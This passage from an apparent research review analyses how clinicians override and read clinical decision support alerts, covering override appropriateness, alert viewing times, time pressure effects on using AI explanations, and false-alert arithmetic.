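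### The 13 percent figure for sepsis alerts

Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 percent of sepsis alerts in 2023. The alerts came from the Epic Sepsis Model, a program from the medical records company Epic that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Mirugwe cites *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) for the figure, but that article doesn't report it. The article compares six scores for predicting which ward patients at Yale New Haven Health will die or need intensive care, and the Epic Sepsis Model is not one of them.

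The figure seems to come from a webinar talk on November 19, 2024, by Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven Health and one of Edelson's co-authors. According to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024), Johnson showed that the Epic model had fired more than 140,000 times across the system in the first ten months of 2023, and that staff had acknowledged 13 percent of the alerts. That is about 460 alerts a day, of which staff did not acknowledge about 400.

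Sepsis Alliance, which hosted the webinar, thanks AgileMD for its support, and AgileMD sells eCART, the rival tool that Yale adopted. The 13 percent figure may well be right, since it came from someone who worked with the hospital's own data. But the recap leaves out what counted as acknowledging an alert and whether the alerts blocked the screen. If they didn't, the figure should be compared with open rates for notifications rather than override rates.

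The recap contrasts the 13 percent with results from eCART, for which nurses completed a sepsis screen or a similar assessment in over 90 percent of patients with raised scores. Because the 13 percent is a share of alerts rather than patients, the two figures can't show whether eCART was better, or by how much.

### Override data from 2025 and 2026

A hospital's overall success rate can depend mostly on which alerts it displays. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a specialist hospital that sorts its prescription alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped the prescription 96.9 percent of the time, warnings 54.2 percent and reminders 0.99 percent. Across all 123,914 alerts, the success rate was 33 percent. If the hospital had switched off the reminders, the rate would have been 56 percent without any prescriber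 behaving differently.

Some alerts have low override rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. Clinicians overrode 37 percent of them. The override rate was 4 percent in emergency care, 52 percent in family and internal medicine and 57 percent in rheumatology.

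Override rates differed even more by whether the patient had taken these painkillers before. Clinicians overrode 845 of 1,412 alerts (60 percent) when the patient had, and 37 of 949 (4 percent) when the patient had not. If a patient has taken a painkiller without trouble, the doctor has a reason to renew it that doesn't depend on the alert. This may also explain some of the gap between specialties, since rheumatologists see many people who take painkillers for years. But doctors renewing old prescriptions out of habit would produce the same numbers.

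An override can also mean that the user plans to act later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. The alert fired 1,243 times, and users overrode it 742 times (59.6 percent). In 650 of those overrides, the user selected a reason indicating that they planned to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. The override rate alone does not distinguish these responses from rejections.

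Prescribers at the Harvard-affiliated practices had to pick a reason from a list to override an interaction alert. In the study's sample of 496 overrides, the most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", chosen 218 times. Reviewers looked for the promised tests in the records of 121 patients whose overrides they considered appropriate. They allowed a set time for each test, such as three weeks for a clotting test on warfarin and 12 weeks for a muscle enzyme test, and found the tests in 43 cases (35.5 percent). Some of the other prescribers may have read the recommendation and forgotten about it. Others may have picked the option because it sounded responsible and cleared the screen, which they could do without knowing what monitoring the alert recommended.

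Prescribers chose "other" 98 times in the same sample and left the explanation box blank in 80 of those cases. Reviewers found a potential reason in the notes for 70 of the 80, so a blank box doesn't show that the prescriber lacked a reason.

### How reviewers judge an override

To find out whether overrides were justified, researchers have clinicians review them against the patient's record, using varying criteria. In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, two pharmacists independently judged 2,448 overrides from 2016 and 2017. They used separate criteria for each type of alert, which included whether the patient had tolerated the drug before and whether the patient was receiving only comfort care. They agreed on 92 percent of the overrides and settled the others by discussion or by consulting a third reviewer. They judged 81.6 percent of all the overrides appropriate.

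In the review of drug interaction alerts in primary care, a panel of physicians and pharmacists classified an override as inappropriate if the drug combination carried a serious risk, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The panel judged 338 of the 496 overrides appropriate, which is the published rate of 68.2 percent. A pharmacist then checked whether the prescribers of those 338 overrides had done what they said they would. They had done so in 214 cases, or 43 percent of the full sample.

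| Setting | Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching hospital | Allergy, interaction, duplicate drug | 73.3% | About 60% |
| Intensive care | Dose, allergy, interaction, age, kidney function | 88.5% | 81.6% |
| Primary care | Interaction | 60.2% | 68.2% |
| Outpatient care | Kidney function | 78.2% | 29.4% |

The last row comes from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of drugs that can be unsafe when the kidneys are weak. It covers 1,718 prescribers, the same number as the interaction study, so the last two rows probably describe the same people. They overrode kidney alerts more often than interaction alerts, yet reviewers found the kidney overrides justified less than half as often. A high override rate therefore can't be taken as a sign that the alerts deserved it. (Neither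 sample was random: the interaction overrides came from the heaviest overriders, and the kidney overrides from 35 providers.)

Other reviews found similar spreads. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, which covers 23 studies, reports that clinicians overrode 46.2 to 96.2 percent of alerts and that 29.4 to 100 percent of those overrides were appropriate. For interaction alerts alone, the appropriate share ranged from 0 to 95 percent. Differences in the alerts, patients and criteria are a more likely cause than careless reviewing, because reviewers within each study agreed closely. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* summarises a study of 157,483 alerts in which 53 percent of overrides were appropriate, ranging from 12 percent for kidney alerts to 92 percent for allergy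 alerts.

Despite these differences, people often quote an override rate without saying whether the overrides were appropriate. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites rates "as high as 96%" as evidence that clinicians ignore most alerts. Only three of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined reported whether overrides were appropriate.

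In the intensive care study, reviewers who did not know which overrides had been judged appropriate also searched for injuries linked to the drugs in question. They found 16.5 possible or definite injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones, about a sixfold difference. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness.

This link is weaker evidence of cause than it looks. Of the 56 overrides linked to injury, only four led to a definite injury, and something else could have been responsible in the other 52. At least 36 of the 56 involved a lengthened QT interval, a change in the heart's electrical cycle that signals a risk of dangerous rhythms. The pharmacists considered the patient's QT interval before the drug when judging overrides, and any reading above 500 milliseconds afterwards counted as an injury. A patient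 who started at 490 was therefore more likely than others both to have an override judged inappropriate and to exceed 500. The adjustment didn't include the starting QT interval, so part of the sixfold difference could exist even if the drugs had no effect.

### Correct overrides without reading

Suppose 100 alerts appear and 20 of them matter. A doctor who reads every alert accepts those 20 and appropriately overrides the other 80. A second doctor reads none of them and overrides all 100. Reviewers would judge 80 percent of the second doctor's overrides appropriate, because 80 of the 100 alerts didn't matter.

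The 81.6 percent appropriateness rate from intensive care is close to the second doctor's score. Clinicians who read carefully and sometimes misjudge a difficult case might also produce that rate, so the rate alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

When few alerts are clinically relevant, doctors can override them all unread and usually be right. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 382 alerts and found 28 of them (7.3 percent) clinically relevant, so overriding every alert would have been right 93 percent of the time. The researchers deliberately chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts across the whole system was probably higher.

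The 20 alerts that matter distinguish the two doctors, because the first doctor accepts them and the second does not. A review that samples only overrides can't show this difference because it leaves out every accepted alert.

In an experiment, researchers can tell whether an override was correct because they know the right answer to each alert. In Baysari and colleagues' test of students, half of the alerts in the final phase signalled a real error in the order. The odds of a correct response were 4.5 times as high when the right answer was to override as when it was to cancel. A habit of overriding would produce that pattern. The students can't all have been overriding every alert, though, because that would have given a score of 50 percent, and they got between 86 and 91 percent right, depending on how many alerts they had seen earlier.

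Experienced clinicians can also correctly override an alert without reading its details because they already know what the software has missed. In the intensive care units, some alerts warned of two anticoagulants when the doctor was switching from one to the other, because the software treated both orders as active. Other alerts fired for acetaminophen (paracetamol) because the patient's record listed an allergy to a product combining it with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone. A doctor who knows the patient needs to see only which drug set off the alert, and would learn nothing new from a paragraph on why two anticoagulants cause bleeding.

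### How long alerts stay on the screen

Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, measured viewing time for 1,226,644 alerts at Duke University's three hospitals and its outpatient clinics between June 2015 and November 2016. The record system logged, to the tenth of a second, when each alert appeared and when a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant closed it.

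Clinicians closed 67 percent of hospital alerts and 39 percent of clinic alerts in under 3 seconds. They closed 26 percent of the hospital alerts in under 2 seconds. The median time to close an alert was 2.4 seconds in the hospital and 3.6 seconds in the clinics.

These figures leave out drug interaction and duplicate drug alerts, which the system couldn't time accurately. Much of the research on overrides concerns those alerts, so the well-known 67 percent doesn't describe how long doctors look at them. Elias and colleagues also left out passive alerts. They excluded viewings longer than ten minutes because they assumed the clinician had turned to something else, but they counted shorter interruptions as viewing time.

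Most of the timed alerts were about paperwork or routine tasks. In the hospitals, 62 percent concerned missing information, billing or documentation, and 34 percent concerned a forgotten action, such as checking the patient's allergies. Only 4 percent warned of a danger to the patient. Those safety alerts stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.1 to 2.6 seconds for the other types.

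Clinicians may have spent longer on safety alerts because they read them more carefully. But safety alerts were also rarer, so clinicians had less chance to learn them by sight, and they were more likely to require a typed reply or a changed order. Hospital alerts that needed a typed reply or a menu choice took a median of 7.1 seconds, against 2.2 to 2.5 seconds for those that a clinician could close with one click. Elias and colleagues suggest that extra steps may make people think longer about critical alerts, but part of the added time must be spent typing or finding the right line in the menu.

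Hospital clinicians took a median of 2.2 seconds to accept or acknowledge an alert and 2.5 seconds to cancel or exit one. Neither response therefore proves whether the clinician read the alert.

The usual figure for time spent on an interaction alert is a median of about 8 seconds. Baysari and colleagues report that it comes from a children's hospital in the United States that recorded more than 100,000 alerts over three years, and that times were shorter for alerts that appeared often. In their own experiment, the students, who were new to such alerts, spent a median of 12 seconds on each, even though they were told to work as fast as possible.

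People spend longer on alerts they have chosen to open. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, primary care doctors chose which passive alerts to open and when. If they didn't go on to the patient's record, the alert stayed on display for a median of 15 seconds, six times as long as the typical hospital alert at Duke. Because the doctors had this choice, the difference doesn't show that they would read an alert if it were made passive.

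### What fits into three seconds

A clinician who reads 240 words a minute can read 12 words in three seconds, if none of that time goes on noticing the alert or moving the mouse. Elias and colleagues published the wording of 12 common alerts, three from each category, so readers can check what a clinician could have read.

| Alert | Words | Seconds to read |
|---|---|---|
| Offer sunglasses to a patient with dilated eyes | 7 | 1.8 |
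| Patient's allergies not verified | 8 | 2 |
| Contrast dye discouraged in patients with poor kidney function | 16 | 4 |
| Anticoagulant and epidural both in place | 26 | 6.5 |
| Patient appears to need irradiated blood | 30 | 7.5 |
| Dosing weight missing | 36 | 9 |

Six of the 12 alerts are 12 words or shorter, so a clinician could read them in full in three seconds. If finding and clicking the button takes one of those seconds, that leaves time to read eight words, and only three of the alerts are that short. A closing time under three seconds is therefore poor evidence that a clinician skipped a message as short as "Patient's eyes are dilated. Please offer sunglasses."

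For the safety alerts, the time an alert stayed open is much better evidence of whether it was read, since all three published examples are longer than 12 words. A quarter of the safety alerts in hospital closed within 2.3 seconds, which is enough time to read nine words but not any of the three examples in full. Another quarter stayed open for at least 11.7 seconds, long enough to read any of them. The median of 5.2 seconds allows about 21 words, enough for the contrast dye alert but not for either of the other two.

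The order of the words also matters. The alert about a missing dosing weight begins with a ten-word sentence about what is missing. The next 16 words explain that without a weight, the software may not be able to help with doses, and the last ten are an instruction to enter one. In three seconds, someone reading from the top gets through the first sentence and two words of the reason. Three-quarters of the hospital alerts about missing information closed within 3.2 seconds. If this one was typical of them, most clinicians saw the problem but closed the alert before they could have finished reading the reason.

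In the 8 seconds spent on an interaction alert, a person can read about 32 words. That could cover the names of the two drugs, the danger and a short recommendation, but not the longer reference text that the alerts in the Harvard-affiliated practices linked to. A 400-word text, for instance, would take 100 seconds to read.

All of these calculations assume that the person is reading the alert for the first time, but a clinician who sees the dosing weight alert every week already knows what it says. Elias and colleagues accept that clinicians may recognise and process some alerts within three seconds, but they think clinicians close many alerts in under two seconds out of habit, with little conscious thought.

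During the study, Duke introduced a new alert for clinic patients with uncontrolled blood pressure. Clinicians had to acknowledge the reading and explain their response, usually by choosing from a list. The median viewing time was 10 seconds in each of the first two months, then fell to 6 seconds in the third month and stayed there. Clinicians had probably learned where the options were and no longer needed to read the text. They may also have stopped looking at the patient's blood pressure, the one part of the alert they couldn't learn through practice. The viewing times would look the same either way, but a hospital could tell the difference by checking whether clinicians chose different responses for slightly raised and dangerously high readings.

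## What time pressure does to the use of explanations

In the cost-benefit account, time pressure raises w, the value of a second, so it should reduce the use of long explanations most. A proper test would compare how people treat the same explanation when they are hurried and when they aren't, but most of the evidence comes from asking busy people why they didn't look. Short viewing times are poor evidence that clinicians are short of time, because clinicians also close alerts quickly when they recognise them.

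### The stars on the TREWS page

Five Johns Hopkins hospitals in and around Maryland use TREWS, a machine learning system that monitors patient records for signs of sepsis. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, describe its alert as passive, an icon in the patient list. Clicking the icon opens a page in the patient's chart. It shows the estimated probabilities of sepsis and death, and includes a question for the prescriber (a physician, nurse practitioner or physician assistant) about whether the patient has sepsis. Prescribers can confirm the alert, dismiss it or leave the question unanswered.

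The same page explains the alert by listing the measurements that went into the model, with the patient's values, and putting a star beside the most important ones. According to Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, the software replaces each of the patient's values, one at a time, with the population average and recalculates the risk. It then stars the measurements that produced the largest changes.

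Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 40 percent. Replacing the patient's high lactate level (a blood measurement that often rises in sepsis) with an average one would lower the risk to 22 percent, a drop of 18 points. Replacing the patient's temperature with an average one would lower it to 37 percent, a drop of 3 points. Lactate would get a star before temperature. The page shows only the star, not the 18 points or the ranking.

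A star is quick to see but takes some thought to interpret. The ranking uses only the size of the change, not its direction, so a value that lowers the risk could also get a star. Replacing values one at a time can also hide important measurements. If two blood tests reflect the same failing kidneys, the other test keeps the risk high when either one is replaced, and neither may get a star.

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at one of the hospitals. They report that competing demands on these clinicians' time limited their ability to explore advanced features such as the importance of each measurement. They give no quotation or count when they discuss this result, so it is unclear how many of the 20 clinicians said this.

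The interviews also point to a reason unrelated to time. The clinicians did not think that understanding the system's logic in a particular case would change their decision. One physician thought it would be enough to know that TREWS was a machine learning tool that mined data. Some used the system while wrongly believing that it checked each measurement against a fixed threshold, as the hospital's previous sepsis alert had done. For clinicians like these, p was close to zero, so the stars would not have been worth studying even if they had more time. Someone who is busy and also expects nothing from an explanation can truthfully give either reason for skipping it.

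According to the logs, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts at the five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020, and prescribers entered an evaluation for 89 percent of them. They entered 53 percent within an hour and 73 percent within three hours. Studies of similar tools typically report responses to between 6 and 45 percent of alerts. If the 20 interviewed clinicians were typical, TREWS users answered the alerts but gave little attention to the explanations.

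Prescribers entered their evaluations on the page that held the stars, so they must have opened that page for at least 89 percent of alerts. The Dutch stroke tool's open rate, counted the same way, was 5 percent. Yet the prescribers reported having little time for the explanation. People open a page for whatever they need from it, and these prescribers needed the answer buttons.

The 53 percent is also based on the time from the alert to the reply, so it doesn't measure haste. A prescriber may have spent much of that time with other patients or examining the patient in question, and someone who replied after 50 minutes could have spent five seconds on the page.

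### Busy units in the TREWS logs

In their log study, Henry and colleagues tested whether busy conditions changed how prescribers responded to alerts for 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert. They counted a unit as busy if it had admitted more than two patients in the previous three hours and more than its own median. Prescribers in busy units were about as likely as others to respond within three hours (adjusted risk ratio 0.99, 95 percent confidence interval 0.96 to 1.03), so a large effect is unlikely.

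Emergency department prescribers see more patients per hour than ward prescribers, but they were 22 percent more likely to answer in time. This difference doesn't show that a heavy workload encourages people to answer, because emergency staff also use the record system more continuously, which gives them more chances to see the icon, and they know less about each patient.

Time pressure might affect how well prescribers answer an alert, even if it doesn't stop them from answering. Prescribers dismissed the alert for 712 of 2,463 patients with sepsis whose alerts were answered within three hours and who later received a substantial course of antibiotics. Henry and colleagues report that dismissals were more likely in the evening and at night. They suggest that when the workload is greater, dismissing an alert may seem faster than evaluating it and completing the documentation.

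The adjusted figures behind that finding are odd. They show dismissals as more common in each shift than in the rest of the day, with risk ratios of 1.12 for the morning, 1.20 for the evening and 1.19 for the night. That can't be right, because the three shifts cover the whole day. The unadjusted ratios of 0.87, 1.04 and 1.15 make more sense, but they don't account for differences between the patients who arrive at different hours. The shifts also differ in more than workload, which is the same problem as with the gap between day and night use of CONCERN's detail screen. Recent admissions, a more direct measure of workload, had no clear association with dismissals after adjustment.

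Even a clear link between workload and dismissals would not show whether prescribers looked at the stars. A prescriber might study them and dismiss the alert because the starred values have another cause, or might confirm the alert without looking at them.

### Child welfare screeners with five to ten minutes

Time pressure is different when a team has several minutes for each decision. In *Sibyl* (2021), Zytek, Liu and colleagues worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A team spent five to ten minutes on each case, mostly going over the details, and decided after one or two minutes of discussion. The county was introducing a model that scored each case from 1 to 20 by how likely the child was to be removed from home within two years.

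Sibyl was a set of screens for explaining that score. One listed the factors that raised or lowered the child's score. Others showed how the score changed when the user altered a factor, or described how the model worked in general.

Zytek and colleagues write that the screeners had almost no interest in learning about the model itself. They did want to know what about the child in each case had produced the score, which is much closer to their own work of weighing risks against protections. In the main test, 13 screeners judged the screen of case-specific factors helpful in 91.8 percent of their 73 case analyses. They judged the screen for changing factors helpful in 16.4 percent, and never chose the one that ranked factors by their general importance.

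Lack of time may partly explain this preference. Screeners said that the general screens held too much information to use during a decision and would suit training better. Zytek and colleagues also suggest that screeners may not have had time to take in more than one screen per case, but they offer other possible explanations, such as the general screens being less relevant to a particular case. Screeners also saw the case-specific screen by default.

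None of these studies observed the tool in live use. The field visits covered screeners working without the model. In a later simulated session, teams saw its scores while deciding on referrals the county had already handled. For the test of Sibyl itself, participants read real descriptions with the names changed, alongside artificial data, and no child's case depended on the answers. The 91.8 percent is a rating of usefulness by people asked to try a tool, and it can't be used to predict how often they would open the same screen with a queue of real referrals.

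### Primary care and a rural clinic

In *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021) showed primary care clinicians a prototype for choosing depression treatments and revised it with their feedback. Henry and colleagues report that the clinicians in that study had too little time to engage deeply with the tool. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that designers should stop explaining every recommendation. They propose explaining, on demand, how the tool's prediction differs from the standard of care.

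This advice fits the older finding that people want an explanation when something looks anomalous. But it also puts the explanation back behind a click, and people have very rarely opened such explanations in everyday use. Because the tool was a prototype, the clinicians could describe what they would have time for, but nobody could count what they opened during appointments.

For *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China* (2021), Wang, Wang and colleagues watched clinicians use a diagnostic tool in a hurry at six clinics in a rural district of Beijing. About six months after the clinics had installed the tool, the researchers spent ten days observing and interviewed 22 clinicians. The tool appeared beside the patient's record and listed possible diagnoses, each with a confidence score. It also highlighted the symptoms behind a suggestion, so clinicians could see a basic explanation without clicking.

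Doctors rarely used the tool. One participant said that a doctor typically saw 75 patients a day, and a visit took about two to four minutes. The tool's designers had assumed a consultation of at least ten minutes, in which the doctor questions the patient, types in the answers, considers a diagnosis and only then records it. Seeing 75 patients would take 12 and a half hours at ten minutes each, compared with three hours and 45 minutes at three minutes each.

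To keep up, doctors typed while they questioned the patient, and they had settled on a diagnosis by the time they had entered the symptoms, so the suggestions came too late to inform it. The tool also offered about 50 screening questions, which doctors avoided because they took too long. Leaving out the medical history saved time but gave the software less information, which made its suggestions less accurate and the doctors less inclined to consult it. Time pressure can therefore lower p as well as raise w.

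Wang and colleagues describe other reasons the doctors had to ignore the tool. Even with half as many patients, the doctors would have had little use for many of its suggestions. Participants estimated that 80 percent of patients came for a repeat prescription or a referral, neither of which called for a detailed diagnosis. The software recommended scans that the clinics had no equipment for and drugs that their pharmacies didn't stock. It also had no codes for traditional Chinese medicine, which some of the doctors practised.

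### Reasons delivered by telephone

Duke University Hospital tried having specialist nurses, rather than emergency doctors, read the output of its Sepsis Watch system. The nurses worked elsewhere in the hospital and saw risk scores for emergency patients. If a patient's risk was high, a nurse read the chart and telephoned the emergency doctor. The model gave no reasons for its scores, so nurses found their own reasons. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) quotes one nurse who would mention the patient's cough and the tests already done, to show that this was not a cold call.

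The doctor no longer had to find or read anything, but the call still took time, and the doctor couldn't choose when it came. One emergency doctor described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow", and even less helpful when it brought no new information. A nurse said it could take an hour or two to reach a doctor who was busy with other patients. These accounts, from interviews with seven doctors and eight nurses, suggest that a busy doctor may object to an explanation because of when it arrives, even when it takes almost no effort to get.

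### A triage experiment with one time limit

Interviews can't show whether time pressure causes people to neglect explanations, because the busiest workplaces also differ from others in their patients, staff and software, which an experiment can hold constant.

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, asked 32 doctors in Vienna to estimate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients from their paper records. For each patient, the doctor made an estimate, saw a computer's estimate and then gave a final one. The doctors believed they were working with two AI systems, but both gave the same estimate for a given patient. They differed only in that one also showed a chart of the factors that had supposedly influenced its estimate.

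The main outcome was how far the doctor moved towards the computer:

weight on advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − computer's estimate)

A doctor who starts at 60 percent, sees an estimate of 40 percent and settles on 53 percent has moved 7 of the 20 points, a weight of 0.35. The median weight was 0.35 without an explanation and 0.31 with one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.115).

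Laxar and colleagues suggest that time pressure may have left doctors too little time to question and understand the advice. They tried to create that pressure with four binders of records and reminders of a four-hour limit. But every doctor had the same limit, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. The limit also wasn't very tight. It allowed about four minutes per patient, and the median doctor finished in 179 minutes, about an hour early.

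A simpler reason for the result could be that the researchers had generated the values in the explanations at random. A doctor who studied the chart carefully would have learned nothing about the patient and might have trusted the advice less. Some doctors questioned particular factors in the chart, so at least some had read it. The experiment is good evidence that adding an uninformative chart doesn't make doctors follow advice more closely, but it provides little evidence about how a hurried doctor would treat a good explanation.

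### Experiments with and without a timer

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) varied time pressure in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended a medicine and briefly explained the choice by giving an intermediate symptom that led to it. The recommended medicine was the best one 60 percent of the time, acceptable but inferior 20 percent of the time and wrong 20 percent of the time.

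In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with timers on the screen and some without. One timer counted down from 60 seconds for each alien and turned red at zero, but participants could take longer. The most relevant outcome here is how often they gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or inferior.

| When the AI's advice appeared | Seconds per alien, no timer | Seconds per alien, timer | Poor advice followed, no timer | Poor advice followed, timer |
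|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the participant answered | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| After a first answer | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

When the AI's advice came first, the timer made people much faster and more likely to follow poor recommendations. Their accuracy fell only from 77 to 74 percent because the advice was usually good. Under the same pressure, the accuracy of people without any AI fell from 66 to 51 percent. Relying on the advice was therefore a sensible way to save time, even though people accepted more of the AI's mistakes.

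Swaroop and colleagues showed a reason next to every recommendation but didn't measure whether anyone read it, so their results don't establish that hurried participants stopped reading the reasons. Checking the reason could even have made things worse when the recommended medicine was inferior. That medicine did treat the alien's symptoms, so a participant who verified the reason and stopped there would have accepted it. To find the better medicine, participants had to go back to the rules. The timer could have cut short the reading of reasons, the search for alternatives, or both.

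A smaller experiment with 159 people switched the timers on and off for the same participants every five minutes. When poor advice was given first, participants followed it 51 percent of the time without timers and 56 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had completed one timed block kept up their speed after the timers disappeared. They seemed to have learned a fast way of doing the task and had no reason to stop using it.

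Less time can also make people follow advice less. Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to form their own answer from the time they had to revise it after seeing the AI's. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, shortening the time for a first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but shortening the time for revision usually reduced it.

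Both results make sense if hurried people tend to keep the first answer they have. In the alien task, that is the AI's answer when the advice comes first, and their own when they commit to one beforehand. Swaroop's participants followed poor advice slightly more under pressure even when they had answered first, which doesn't quite fit. The order still matters for hospital tools. A drug interaction alert appears after the doctor has chosen a drug, so a hurried doctor should be more likely to override it. A risk score may appear before the doctor has formed an opinion, so a hurried doctor could be more likely to agree with it. The doctor might leave the explanation unread in both cases.

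Specialists may react to pressure less strongly than online participants. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) collected 560 estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, half of them made under time pressure. On a scale from 0 to 1, average reliance on the AI's advice was 0.49 without pressure and 0.55 with it. Confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5. Like the alien experiments, this study measured how people used the advice but not whether they looked at the reasons for it.

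The missing experiment would put the explanation behind a click, vary the time limit and count the clicks. Swaroop and colleagues suggest testing advice that people must click to see.

### Matching open rates to workload

Most of the field evidence on time pressure is self-reported. Observers timed cases in Colorado and watched consultations in Beijing, but the reasons people gave for skipping material came largely from interviews. Being too busy is also a comfortable reason for a doctor to give, because it sounds conscientious. Saying "I didn't think it would teach me anything" may sound arrogant, especially to a researcher who helped build the tool.

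A log study could check these answers. For each alert, it would record whether the clinician opened the explanation, how long it stayed open, how many patients the clinician was responsible for at the time, and how many were waiting. It could then compare each clinician's busy hours with their quiet ones. If clinicians open 5 percent of explanations in quiet hours and 3 percent in busy ones, time pressure matters, but removing it would still leave 95 percent unopened.

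A study would need about 1,500 alerts in each condition to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small. In practice it would need more, because alerts seen by the same doctor are not independent. That is still feasible, since the Dutch stroke trial alone logged 3,848 notifications, but its published counts do not show how busy the doctor was at each one.

Busy hours also bring sicker patients and more alerts, either of which could change how often people open explanations. Researchers could get a cleaner comparison by studying days when a colleague is unexpectedly absent, which adds work without changing who falls ill. The alien experiments give a reason to be cautious even about this comparison. If doctors learn to skip explanations during hectic weeks and keep the habit in quieter ones, their open rates will be equally low in both, and time pressure will seem to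 have no effect. Comparing new staff who start in busy units with those who start in quiet ones would help reveal this habit.

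## Alert volume, false alerts and repetition

Clinicians and researchers often blame unread alerts on alert fatigue, a decline in response that they attribute to receiving many alerts. The term covers three problems that can occur separately. Forty correct warnings a day about forty different patients are a problem of volume. Two warnings a week that are both wrong are a problem of false alerts. A correct warning that reappears every time a doctor renews the same prescription is a problem of repetition.

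In the cost-benefit account, a high volume of alerts raises w, because each second spent on one alert leaves less time for the others. False alerts lower p, the chance that reading will change the decision. Repetition also lowers p, even if the alert is true, because the doctor already knows what it contains. Shorter text would help a doctor who gets too many alerts, but it would do little for one whose alerts are mostly false.

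### The arithmetic of false alerts

Suppose a tool monitors 1,000 patients for a condition that 2 percent of them have. It detects 80 percent of the affected patients and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others.

true alerts = 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.80 = 16

false alerts = 1,000 × 0.98 × 0.10 = 98

share of alerts that are true = 16 ÷ (16 + 98) = 14 percent

Six out of seven alerts are false, although the tool is right about most sick patients and most healthy ones. There are so many healthy patients that even a small error rate among them produces more false alerts than true ones. On a ward where 10 percent of patients have the condition, the same tool would produce 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, so 47 percent of its alerts would be true.

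If each rationale takes 20 seconds to read, all 114 take 38 minutes. The staff will also have noticed some of the 16 sick patients themselves. If they already know about 12, only four alerts are for patients they had missed. For a doctor who would otherwise dismiss the alert, p is then at most 4 in 114, or 3.5 percent, so opening a rationale seldom helps. Reading them all could still be worthwhile, since nine and a half minutes per extra patient found is little time if the condition is deadly. But the doctor sees the alerts one at a time, so nearly every reading seems wasted.

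A clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said of the hospital's sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." Another said false positives were tolerable when the danger was serious. That fits the inequality, because a large v can make up for a small p.

### False alerts in practice

*Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* describes the "cry-wolf phenomenon", in which irrelevant alerts are thought to make users less sensitive to later ones. The findings in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, fit this idea. Of the 48 studies that examined alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects. Several linked frequent false or unhelpful alerts to staff ignoring alarms, and in some hospitals nurses avoided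 the alarms or turned them off. But many false alarms also mean a high total number of alarms, so the effect of false alerts is hard to separate from that of volume in these studies.

Baysari and colleagues varied alert volume and relevance separately in an experiment with 127 students. The students first entered 60 drug orders. Depending on the group, alerts interrupted 10, 50 or 80 percent of these orders, and either a low or a high share of the alerts pointed to a real error. Every student then entered 20 more orders and saw the same ten alerts, half of which were relevant. The analysis covered only this final phase, so any differences between the groups came from their earlier experience.

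| Alerts during the first 60 orders | Median viewing time in the final phase | Correct responses in the final phase |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15.6 seconds | 86.7% |
| 30 | 10.8 seconds | 91.1% |
| 48 | 10.2 seconds | 86.2% |

The share of relevant alerts did not affect viewing time or accuracy. Baysari and colleagues suggest that the students couldn't tell how reliable the alerts were because nobody told them whether their responses were correct. Hospital doctors rarely get that feedback either. A false alert may therefore discourage reading only if the user discovers that it was false, as a doctor would when the software warns about a drug the patient has stopped taking.

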